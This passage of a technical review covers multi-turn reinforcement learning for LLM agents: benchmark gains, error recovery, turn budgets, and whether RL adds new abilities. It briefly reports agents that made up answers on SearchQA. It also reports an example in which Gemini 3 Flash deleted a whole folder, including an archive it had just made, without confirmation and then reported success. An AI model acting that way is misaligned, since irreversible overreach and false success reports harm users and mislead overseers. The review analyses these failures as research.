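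Their algorithm, LOOP, resembles GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Restoring that division lowered the standard test score to 61.9%, which fits Feng and colleagues' warning about it. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, which is not RL in the strict sense, raised the score to 58.3% and achieved about 60% of LOOP's gain. Training the model to imitate the benchmark's reference solutions produced a score of only 6.2%.

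Changes in the agent's behavior explain much of the gain. On the roommate task, the untrained model assumed that the user's roommates were the user's friends in the payment app, and sent reminders to the wrong people. The trained model looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. Across the development tasks, words like "assuming" became about 30 times rarer in the agent's reasoning, and it looked up documentation 4.7 times per attempt, up from 3.0. After a failed function call, it gave up about a third as often as before training.

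Surprisingly, 72 tasks were enough to train the agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that it avoided overfitting because its attempts varied. When they ran the trained agent 100 times on one task, it succeeded 98 times, with 94 different sequences of function calls.

Later work reached similar scores with much smaller models. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three newer Qwen models on AppWorld's 90 available training tasks. Their GRPO figures below are averages over three training runs, whereas the 2025 figures come from repeated tests of a single trained model.

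| Model and method | Standard test, before | Standard test, after | Harder test, before | Harder test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, LOOP (2025) | 39.2 | 71.3 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO (2026) | 17.8 | 66.3 | 10.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GRPO (2026) | 19.5 | 72.8 | 12.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, GRPO (2026) | 37.3 | 75.0 | 27.8 | 66.7 |

The 4-billion-parameter model started far behind the 2025 model and ended close to it. The three newer models also started almost 20 points apart on the standard test and finished within 9 points of one another.

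Xu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 study, improved AppWorld results further by linking eight training runs. Each run periodically compares its validation score with the others'. A run that has fallen far behind copies the weights of a better one and changes some settings, such as the learning rate. With Qwen3.5-4B, the linked runs beat eight independent runs that used the same amount of computing. On the logic puzzles, independent runs with poorly chosen settings lost their early gains and ended at 40.9% on average, against 75.4% with tuned settings. Linked runs that started with the same poor settings reached 76.4%. A small reported gain may therefore reflect the settings more than what RL can do in that environment.

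In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on three kinds of tasks with the same configuration, using GRPO and a reward of 0 or 1. For software engineering, the agent had to fix real bugs using only a command line, with up to 100 turns. For web research, it had to answer questions that require evidence from several pages. For general tool use, it had to handle everyday requests, such as placing orders and moving money, in simulated applications.

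| Domain | Success at start | Success at end | Peak | Response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 0.11 | 0.43 | about 0.6 | 13,000 to 33,000 |
| Web research | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.65 | under 3,000 to about 40,000 |
| General tool use | 0.48 | 0.55 | about 0.7 | 1,000 to over 5,000 |

These success rates were measured on the training tasks during training, so they are weaker evidence than results from a separate test. This probably matters little for the software agent. Its 60 training steps, with a batch size of 16, could cover at most 960 of the 4,574 available tasks, so few tasks should have repeated. Noise is a bigger concern, because the success rates peaked 13 to 17 points above where they ended. The 7-point gain in general tool use could therefore be mostly fluctuation, but the other two gains are too large for that.

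Attempts grew longer in all three domains, whereas in BabyAI they grew shorter. The same kind of reward can favor either change, since an agent that wanders around a small grid succeeds more often by being direct, and one that answers a hard research question from its first search result succeeds more often by reading further.

### Why some environments gain more than others

The easiest improvements come from learning how the environment works. Before reinforcement learning, an agent can choose the right action and still fail because it writes a command the program doesn't accept. In AppWorld, training cut the execution errors in a 32-billion-parameter model's code from 0.23 to 0.08 per turn.

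Environments differ in how clearly they report such mistakes. ALFWorld returns a stock message, "Nothing happens." WebShop gives no error message, according to *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026). If the agent clicks something that isn't on the page, WebShop returns the same page. An untrained agent can waste many turns this way, but after thousands of attempts it learns which actions have an effect.

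A strong general model can also do badly on WebShop. *ARLArena* (2026) reports a 26.6% success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without training on the task, compared with 63.0% for Bian and colleagues' trained 3-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different setups, so the comparison is rough. Still, GPT-5.2 surely has the general ability to choose a shirt of the right size, so its low score suggests that much of what agents learn from RL here is specific to WebShop. That would also explain why they improve far less in environments they have not seen.

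Avoiding invalid actions explains only part of the gains. In the training runs of *PGPO* (2026), which penalized invalid actions, such actions made up 1.69% of WebShop actions overall and 0.13% in the last 30 steps. In ALFWorld, the figures were 0.33% and 0.04%. Invalid actions must therefore have been rare from the start or have disappeared very early, so most of the later improvement in those runs must have come from better choices among valid actions.

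In SearchQA, the agent can only search or answer, so it gains little from learning the interface, and the remaining difficulty is finding the right fact. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 79.6 to 91.8 on easy questions. On hard questions, which make up 70% of the test, its score rose from 10.4 to only 26.6. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify their trained agents' failures, and in 23.8% of those on SearchQA, the agent had guessed or made up an answer instead of gathering the information it needed.

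Exact-match scoring also makes the gains harder to interpret, because it rejects correct answers that aren't worded like the reference. In Bian and colleagues' search tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 averaged 25.4%, slightly below the untrained Qwen2.5-3B model's 26.0%. As they point out, such scores partly measure how well a model fits the test's format, so some of the gain may come from learning that format.

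Sparse feedback is a less convincing explanation for SearchQA. ALFWorld also gives no reward until the task is complete, and its error message is uninformative, yet it shows the largest gains of the five. A reward at the end is enough unless nearly every attempt fails. That may be why Bian and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model improved so little on SciWorld, the simulated science laboratory, rising only from 4.8 to 14.4. The need for scientific knowledge and the limit of 15 turns may also have held it back.

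Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem of sparse feedback with an AppWorld task in which the agent must move a wake-up alarm to an earlier time and switch off two others. GRPO gives an attempt that completes two of these three steps the same reward as one that only reads the list of alarms, because both fail. ProCredit instead reruns the task's checks after every turn and rewards each turn for the checks it newly satisfies. A group in which every attempt fails can then still be useful for training if the attempts made different amounts of progress. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this was true of 54.9% of the groups in which every attempt failed.

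ProCredit raised that model's standard test score from GRPO's 66.3% to 71.5%. This 5.2-point gain is useful but small compared with the 48.5 points that GRPO had already gained from the final outcome alone. Adding each attempt's progress to its total reward gave 65.4%, no better than GRPO, so the benefit depends on crediting the turn that made the progress. With the 35-billion-parameter model, ProCredit reached 78.7%, and another method that used only final outcomes reached 78.5%. Larger models fail less often, so the extra feedback can improve them less.

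### Tasks solved during training and then lost

An agent's average score can rise while its performance on some individual tasks gets worse. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run and usually keep the one with the best validation score. To see what the other checkpoints could do, Bian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 500 steps to answer questions with a search tool, saved a checkpoint every 5 steps, and tested all 100 on the same held-out questions.

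The final checkpoint answered 2,808 questions correctly. There were 4,553 questions, 62% more, that at least three of the 100 checkpoints answered correctly. The final checkpoint therefore failed at least 1,745 questions that three or more earlier checkpoints had answered correctly. In all five domains tested, including WebShop and ALFWorld, the best single checkpoint solved fewer tasks than all the checkpoints of its run combined.

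Bian and colleagues call this capability forgetting, but the figure of 62% probably overstates how much the model forgot, because three successes out of 100 is a low threshold. If every checkpoint independently had a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would have an 88% chance of reaching three successes, even though no checkpoint could answer it reliably. Neighboring checkpoints are not independent, but small changes in the weights can easily change whether a borderline answer is correct. A fairer comparison would also give the final checkpoint 100 attempts at each question.

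Some of the lost ability can be recovered. Bian and colleagues used the best checkpoint as a student and the older ones as teachers. The student attempts the training tasks again, and where it fails and a teacher does better, training moves the student's word choices toward the teacher's. This raised the 3-billion model's average on seven search benchmarks from 35.6% to 38.4%, and the 7-billion model's from 38.8% to 46.2%. WebShop success rose from 63.0% to 66.0%.

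The student also becomes unable to do some tasks during this process. On 2,000 validation questions, a Qwen3-4B student learned to answer 60 that it had previously failed but began to fail 45 that it had previously answered correctly, so its accuracy rose by only 0.75 points. The most accurate of the older checkpoints could answer 57 of the questions the student still missed, and a weaker one from halfway through the run could answer 78.

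## What changes within a trajectory: single steps, error recovery and turn budgets

An agent can complete more tasks by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these RL improves, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the two environments where single actions could be scored, the trained agent chose slightly worse actions than its base model in ordinary situations, but clearly better ones just after an error. Repairs take extra turns, which may be why the trained agents lost their advantage when the turn budget was tight.

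### What a repair is worth

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example of error recovery. A user wants a spending limit worth 20,000 yuan. In a single turn, the agent converts the sum to dollars and sets the limit, but it enters 20,000 instead of the converted amount. It notices the error when it reads the results and corrects the limit to 2,857.14, which takes an extra turn.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much such repairs can matter. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the attempt. Without retries, the agent succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If it can retry once after each error and the retry works 20% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the whole task with probability 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%. If the retry works half the time, the task succeeds 60% of the time. But a budget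 of exactly ten turns leaves no turns for retries, so the success rate is 35% at either retry rate.

| First try works | Retry works | Success with spare turns | Success with exactly ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | never | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 20% | 43% | 35% |
| 90% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| 88% | 50% | 54% | 28% |

The agent in the last row makes slightly more errors than the others but repairs half of them. It does better than the agent in the second row when the budget allows extra turns, and worse when it doesn't. If training turned the second agent into the last one, whether the training had helped would depend only on the turn budget.

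The calculation assumes that an error has no effect on later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models are more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes are still in the context. Larger models had the same problem, although reasoning before answering reduced it. Even a repaired error may therefore make the rest of the attempt harder.

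### The same state, before and after training

To compare single actions fairly, Zhu and colleagues tested the base and trained models from the same states. They took intermediate states from recorded attempts, half by each model, and gave both models the full history up to that point. Each model then produced 16 possible next actions, and the researchers compared the average quality of the two sets. The main test used Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO.

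They scored actions in FrozenLake by their exact Q-value, the discounted reward an agent would earn by taking the action and then playing perfectly, with a discount factor of 0.95. If the goal is six moves away, a move toward it is worth about 0.77 (0.95⁵). A move in the wrong direction makes the whole route eight moves long, so it is worth about 0.70 (0.95⁷). If only seven turns remain, that wrong move is worth 0 because the agent can no longer arrive in time.

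The second environment was DeepCoder-MT, where the agent submits a program, sees the results of unit tests (automatic checks of the program's output) and can revise it, with up to ten turns. An action's score is the share of tests the submitted program passes.

The trained model had the higher average in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states, though some of the remaining states may have been ties. Its average quality overall was no higher than the base model's, and if anything slightly lower. It was worse early in the attempts, but the gap narrowed as they went on and eventually reversed.

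Zhu and colleagues also tracked both measures during training. They fixed a pool of 512 states for each environment and scored eight next actions per state at every checkpoint. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single programs fell by 0.097. FrozenLake showed the same pattern. The states all came from the base model's attempts, so the trained model had to continue histories increasingly unlike its own. That may explain some of the decline, though the test with states from both models also found no improvement.

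The decline is consistent with the training reward. An agent in FrozenLake earned the same reward whether it reached the goal in 10 moves or 70, whereas the Q-value penalizes every detour. On DeepCoder-MT, submitting a rough program early can be a good decision if the test results show what to fix and nine submissions remain, even though that program gets a low score. Some of the apparent loss in step quality may therefore be a reasonable use of a generous turn budget.

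### After an error

For the error test, Zhu and colleagues made a random move in FrozenLake and kept the resulting state if it was farther from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had the smaller model Qwen3-1.7B alter the current program and kept the state if the altered program passed fewer tests. Both models being tested then continued from these worse states.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
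| States where the trained model acts better, all states | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States where the trained model acts better, after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Base model's success when continuing after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model's success when continuing after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The change between the first two rows is the best evidence that RL improved error recovery specifically. The higher success rates are weaker evidence of this, because the trained model also succeeds more often when it starts a task from the beginning.

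Zhu and colleagues call these damaged states proxies for real errors. Agents may find their own mistakes harder to repair than injected ones. Li and Cai cite results from the ReflecTool-Bench benchmark, where agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognizing errors from outside. Zhu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real errors from BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. They collected 191 partial attempts that contained a failed tool call, about half from each model, and had both models take one more action from each. The trained model corrected the call 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

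Li and Cai's own results suggest the opposite. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to mark every error in Qwen3-8B's attempts at BFCL and at τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and to judge whether the agent later fixed it. Before training, 84% of attempts contained at least one error, and the agent recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps. Ordinary RL with the Reinforce++ algorithm reduced the number of errors but barely changed the recovery rate.

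Two differences may explain the conflict. First, Li and Cai's RL run had a small effect overall, raising the average score from 39.6 to 41.3. Second, they measured recovery from whatever errors each model made. If training eliminates the easy errors, those that remain are harder to fix, so a better agent can have the same recovery rate. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both models identical errors.

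ALFWorld is a third environment where researchers can score single steps, because a program can compute the shortest solution from any state. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used ALFWorld to study failed attempts by three Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters, before any agent training. In 59% of the failures, the agent took an action that moved it farther from completing the task or made the task unsolvable. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agents then spent about 20 more turns without recovering.

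He and colleagues replayed 72 of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures from the first such mistake. Without help, the model succeeded in 8% of the replays. Replacing the mistake with the right action raised the success rate to 59%. Helping the model recover, by leaving the mistake in place and forcing the right action on the next two turns, raised it about as much, to 58%.

Outcome rewards alone may not teach this skill, because RL can only reinforce a recovery that occurs in one of the agent's own attempts. After He and colleagues trained the model by distillation, a form of imitation, the right action still had a probability below 1% at each of these mistakes, so a group of eight attempts would rarely include it. Zhu and colleagues' base model, by contrast, already succeeded from 38.6% of the damaged FrozenLake states, which gave RL many recoveries to reinforce. The gap is partly due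 to selection, since He and colleagues replayed only failed attempts. Still, RL probably strengthens recovery most where the base model already sometimes recovers.

The training method PivotOPD supplies the missing examples by having a teacher model name a good action at each suspected mistake and on the next few turns. The agent learns from these actions as well as from the usual outcome reward. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter agent recovered in the 72 replays about nine times as often as before. The benefit to overall success varied. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the full method reached 73.7%, compared with 72.5% for a version trained only to avoid mistakes. On WebShop, adding recovery training raised the same model's best validation score by 21.5 points.

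Recovering from only some errors may do little to help agents complete a task. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some errors, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to fix, so these figures can't show how much recovery itself contributed.

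### Familiar actions in unfamiliar sequences

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the trained agent's behavior had moved from the base model's. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, they calculated the negative log-probability of each action's text under the base model, which is higher for actions the base model is less likely to produce. It averaged 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

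A difference of 1.95 means the base model gives the trained agent's typical action about one-seventh the probability of its own typical action (e^−1.95 = 0.14). This gap is small for one action, but over 20 actions it multiplies to a factor of roughly 10¹⁷, so the base model could produce any one of these actions fairly easily and still almost never produce the whole sequence.

For whole attempts, the researchers added up the log-likelihood ratio over turns:

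LLR = Σₜ [ log π_RL(rₜ | hₜ) − log π_base(rₜ | hₜ) ]

Here rₜ is everything the model writes in turn t, including its reasoning, and hₜ is the history before it. A positive total means the attempt is more likely under the trained model. Successful attempts reached about 228 for the trained agent and about 26 for the base model. The gap was still 185.9 when Zhu and colleagues compared attempts of similar length on the same tasks, so length alone does not explain it.

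They suggest that RL teaches the model to combine ordinary actions into reliable long sequences. The data fit that explanation but also fit others. A model's own text is, on average, more likely under that model than under any other, so even a change in writing style would produce a positive total. Also, the first measure includes only actions, while the second includes reasoning too, so much of the total could come from a new way of reasoning. The step-quality and error tests are better evidence about what the agent does well.

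### When turns run short

Zhu and colleagues trained agents with a fixed turn budget, then tested them with a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it. The prompt always stated how many turns remained. For these tests, they added BFCL and InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database. The table shows pass@8 for Qwen3-8B, the percentage of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts. "Mixed" is BudgetMix, a version of GRPO that varies the budget during training.

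| Task and full budget | Base, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Mixed, quarter | Base, full | GRPO, full | Mixed, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 turns | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 turns | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

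With the full turn budget, GRPO beat the base model on all four tasks, by 7 to 20 points. It fell behind on all four with a quarter of the budget, but only the 11.3-point loss on DeepCoder-MT is large. The other losses are between 1 and 3 points and could easily be noise. The 4-billion-parameter model also lost 4.8 points on DeepCoder-MT and hardly changed on the other tasks. With half the budget, GRPO was ahead on all four tasks for both models.

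A tight turn budget makes some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but this can't explain the loss on DeepCoder-MT, where every submission is a complete program and an agent could in principle solve any task in its first turn. That loss most likely comes from a learned habit. The agent trained only with ten turns available, so it may have learned to submit a draft and then improve it, and it kept doing so when it had no turns left for improvements.

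Pass@8 complicates the comparison. Eight varied attempts are more likely to include a success than eight similar ones, even if each attempt is equally likely to succeed. If RL made the agent's attempts more alike, its pass@8 could fall while its chance of success on a single attempt stayed the same or rose.

RL makes only some agents depend on more turns. In *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026), a Qwen3-4B agent took more turns as training went on, and its test scores rose with the number of turns allowed. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), the search agent's responses became shorter during RL, and it finished more questions within its tool-call limit. In *ASTRA* (2026), 14B and 32B agents improved while their average number of steps stayed almost constant at about three. A tight turn budget should mainly hurt agents that learned to take more turns.

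### Training with many budgets

BudgetMix changes only the turn budget. For each task, it randomly picks one of ten budgets, from 10% to 100% of the full budget, and states it in the prompt. An attempt that runs out of turns earns zero. On DeepCoder-MT, the agent might have one turn for one task and eight for the next, so it won't always have a second turn to fix a poor first program. With GRPO, all 16 attempts at a task share the same budget so that none earns a high advantage just because it had more turns than the others.

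Zhu and colleagues combined BudgetMix with GRPO, PPO and GiGPO. Averaged over algorithms, tasks and both model sizes, BudgetMix beat fixed-budget training by 7.5 points at a quarter of the full budget, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three-quarters. At the full budget, it still scored higher in 22 of 24 comparisons, by about 1 point on average.

At a quarter of the turn budget on DeepCoder-MT, BudgetMix with GRPO scored 14 points above fixed-budget GRPO but only 2.7 above the base model, so most of its advantage came from avoiding the loss that fixed-budget training caused. Single-step quality stayed stable or rose slightly during BudgetMix training. The decline in single-step quality under ordinary GRPO is therefore avoidable, which fits the idea that agents learn to be careless when extra turns carry no penalty.

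*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) used an earlier form of this idea, adjusting the length of attempts during training so that web agents would learn to explore and backtrack. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and Oxford tested budget training more broadly in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld and BabyAI, with limits on turns, tool calls or tokens.

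Even RL that rewarded only task success improved on the base model within stated budgets, so the reversal on DeepCoder-MT does not always occur. Rewards that took the budget into account generally did even better. On AppWorld, this was partly because agents learned to do more in each turn. With ten turns, three of the budget-trained 9-billion-parameter agents made about 1.9 function calls per turn, while the agent trained only on task success made about one. BudgetMix agents could not do this because their prompt allowed exactly one action per turn.

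Lamb and colleagues' results also suggest that BudgetMix, which stops every attempt when its turns run out, might work better if it let attempts continue but gave them zero reward for exceeding the budget. Across eight experiments, agents trained with stopped attempts averaged 7.6 points behind the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points when attempts could continue. Letting attempts overrun gives the algorithm extra actions to discourage, but it takes more computation. Most of these comparisons used a single training run per method, so the ranking is tentative.

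### When rewards for single steps help

The other remedy is to reward good steps directly. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues used exact Q-values as rewards, which preserved the agent's advantage over the base model at tight turn budgets. GiGPO and PPO also helped, without exact step scores. With the 4-billion-parameter model and a quarter of the turn budget, they scored 38.4 and 38.5, compared with 28.7 for GRPO and 30.3 for the base model.

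These methods helped little under tight budgets on the more realistic tasks. On DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the budget, agents trained with GRPO, GiGPO or PPO scored below the base model at both sizes. GiGPO needs recurring states, which are rare when every state contains a different program. Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of each action, from 0 to 10, as rewards, but even from this strong judge, the ratings did not help consistently on BFCL.

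By contrast, *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) reports that agents learn better when a judge's step rewards supplement the outcome reward. The results may differ because the judge in *OpenClaw-RL* sees what happened after each action, whereas Zhu and colleagues' judge had to rate the action before the environment carried it out. ProCredit's gains on AppWorld also came from checking the results of each turn. Step rewards seem to help when a step's effect can be verified reliably, but few real tasks allow that for every action.

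### Actions that cannot be undone

Better recovery has no value when a mistake is permanent. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends money to the wrong account, spare turns may not help, so it has to get that step right the first time. For such tasks, the last column of the invented example applies, and the agent that repairs errors better but does slightly worse on first tries is the worse choice. Pass@8 is also the wrong measure, because seven failed bank transfers could do a lot of damage before the eighth succeeds.

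Zhu and colleagues warn about this risk, but their experiments don't measure it directly. A bad program in DeepCoder-MT does no lasting harm, because the agent can replace it. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole is permanent, but the average Q-value mixes these falls with harmless detours, so a lower average doesn't show that the trained agent fell more often. A direct test would count irreversible errors separately, before and after training.

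The concern is still reasonable, because most training environments reset for every attempt. An agent that breaks something loses at most that attempt's reward, and it loses nothing if it repairs the damage in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives an example of carelessness in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive one file and then delete everything in a folder. It deleted everything without asking for confirmation, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. The example does not link this behavior to RL.

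Developers can also reduce the number of permanent actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they change nothing, can be reversed exactly, can only be compensated for, or allow no remedy. Once an agent has taken an action of the last two kinds, a better model cannot undo the harm, but better tools can prevent it, for example by making deletions reversible or by leaving irreversible steps until the end of a task. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and use what it has learned. This makes recovery skills useful again, but only where developers control the environment, since restoring a checkpoint can't recall a sent email.

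## New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

If RL only makes an agent more reliable at tasks its base model sometimes solves, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and developers who want a more capable agent would do better to improve pretraining. To test whether RL also adds abilities, researchers give the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem and compare their coverage, the share of problems each model solves at least once.

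The results conflict. On single-turn mathematics, RL often lowers coverage when the number of attempts is large. In experiments with agents, it sometimes raises coverage and sometimes lowers it, even on the same puzzle.

### Why pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers run n attempts (at least k), count the c successes, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

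C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts drawn from the n contain no success. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, pass@8 is 0.24. The formula averages over every possible draw, so it gives a steadier estimate than a few separate batches of eight would. This advantage disappears when k equals n, because the estimate is then 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. One lucky success in 64 attempts then gives the same estimate as 64 successes.

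Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first on 50% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The training clearly improved pass@1 but seriously reduced pass@128. Training can also barely change pass@1 while greatly improving pass@k. For example, if the success rate on a hard problem rises from 0.1% to 2%, pass@1 rises by only 0.019, but pass@64 rises from 0.06 to 0.73. The two metrics can change so differently because pass@1 mostly reflects the problems a model solves often, while pass@k at large k depends on the ones it almost never solves.

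### The view that RL only sharpens the base model

This view goes back largely to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025). The researchers compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images, all single-turn tasks. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128.

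A model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and over hundreds of attempts such luck could inflate the base model's coverage. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest questions that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck explains little there. The programming results support the same conclusion, and a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by chance.

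Part of the explanation is that GRPO gets no training signal from problems on which every attempt fails. Its updates also concentrate probability on solutions that already succeed, so the model can stop producing rarer ones. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could extend the range of problems a model can solve. They also suggested that multi-turn interaction with an environment might let RL go further.

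The first of two kinds of reply is that the RL runs were too short. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged training, as evidence that longer runs can broaden coverage. The gains tend to come on tasks where the base model's coverage is low.

The other reply is to change the training, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) do in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They first sample each problem up to 256 times to find the ones a model rarely or never solves. They then train the model to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of these, and afterwards train it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points above that of the base models.

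We can't tell from that gain what RL achieves alone, because the teacher's solutions are introduced before RL starts. The gain is consistent with Yue and colleagues' own result on distillation. The control group in Cai and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to the dispute. There, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, so it neither extended coverage nor narrowed it much.

### Adding turns to the measure

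For an agent, extra attempts can't always replace extra turns. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent can't look up the answer, no matter how many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns. At T = 0, the agent has no tools, and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

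They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer HotPotQA questions with a search tool that returns the best match from ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The training set had 100 "bridge" questions, like the one about the director, and 100 "comparison" questions, where the agent can look up two things independently. They trained one copy of the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with up to five turns per attempt and a reward for exactly correct answers. They trained another copy with SFT to imitate one example trajectory for each of the same questions, which they had assembled from the dataset's annotations of relevant paragraphs.

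The test used 100 new questions of each kind and 100 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which the models had to solve without tools. Every model made 64 attempts at each problem. The HotPotQA results below are from runs that allowed five turns.

| Test set | Base, pass@1 | SFT, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | Base, solved in 64 | SFT, solved in 64 | GRPO, solved in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
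| Bridge questions | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Comparison questions | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| MATH-500 | 42.5% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 84 | 89 | 84 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL teaches agents to solve problems that need searches that depend on earlier results, whereas imitation makes them lose the ability to solve some of these problems. On bridge questions, the GRPO model is 3 points behind the base model at k = 1 and 4 points ahead at k = 64. Under the sharpening view, the base model should have gained on the GRPO model as k increased.

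However, the bridge result rests on six questions. The GRPO model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time (exact two-sided sign test). The evidence for a difference between GRPO and SFT is stronger. The GRPO model solved nine bridge questions that the SFT model missed and missed one that the SFT model solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time by the same test. The choice of training method therefore probably affected coverage. It is harder to say whether RL raised coverage or imitation lowered it, since the SFT model's three gains and seven losses against the base model could also easily be due to chance.

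Other results from the same study indicate how much noise to expect. The SFT model, which had no mathematics in its training, solved five more MATH-500 problems than the base model, a larger change than GRPO's on bridge questions. A GRPO checkpoint from step 850 solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model. A second RL run, which added a bonus for unusual searches and stopped early at step 700, also solved 78. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. If a model solves a question on 2% of attempts, it has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so only one of two identical models would solve the question 40% of the time.

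The fall in pass@1 on bridge questions is odd, because the training rewarded single-attempt success. Zhai and colleagues interpret it as a tradeoff in which the model lost reliability and gained capability. More varied searches may be enough to explain it. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the GRPO model tried an average of 45.5 different sequences of search queries, compared with 40.1 for the base model. More variety can lower the success rate of a typical attempt and still raise the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds. The base model might gain as much from a higher sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature and list testing others among the most important remaining checks.

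The SFT model tried only 14.7 different sequences. All its training examples followed one of two templates, so its lower coverage may come from these narrow demonstrations rather than from imitation in general.

### What the turn limits add

Zhai and colleagues trace the improvement to how the agent uses the paragraphs it finds. In all five newly solved bridge questions, the base model had retrieved the right first paragraph but didn't use it to build a useful second search. For example, it took the wrong name from the paragraph or reworded the first question. The GRPO model copied the right name directly.

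If this were the main source of the gain, the GRPO model should lead only when the agent has at least two searches. The results for other turn limits don't show that.

| Searches allowed | Base, bridge questions solved in 64 | GRPO, bridge questions solved in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 |
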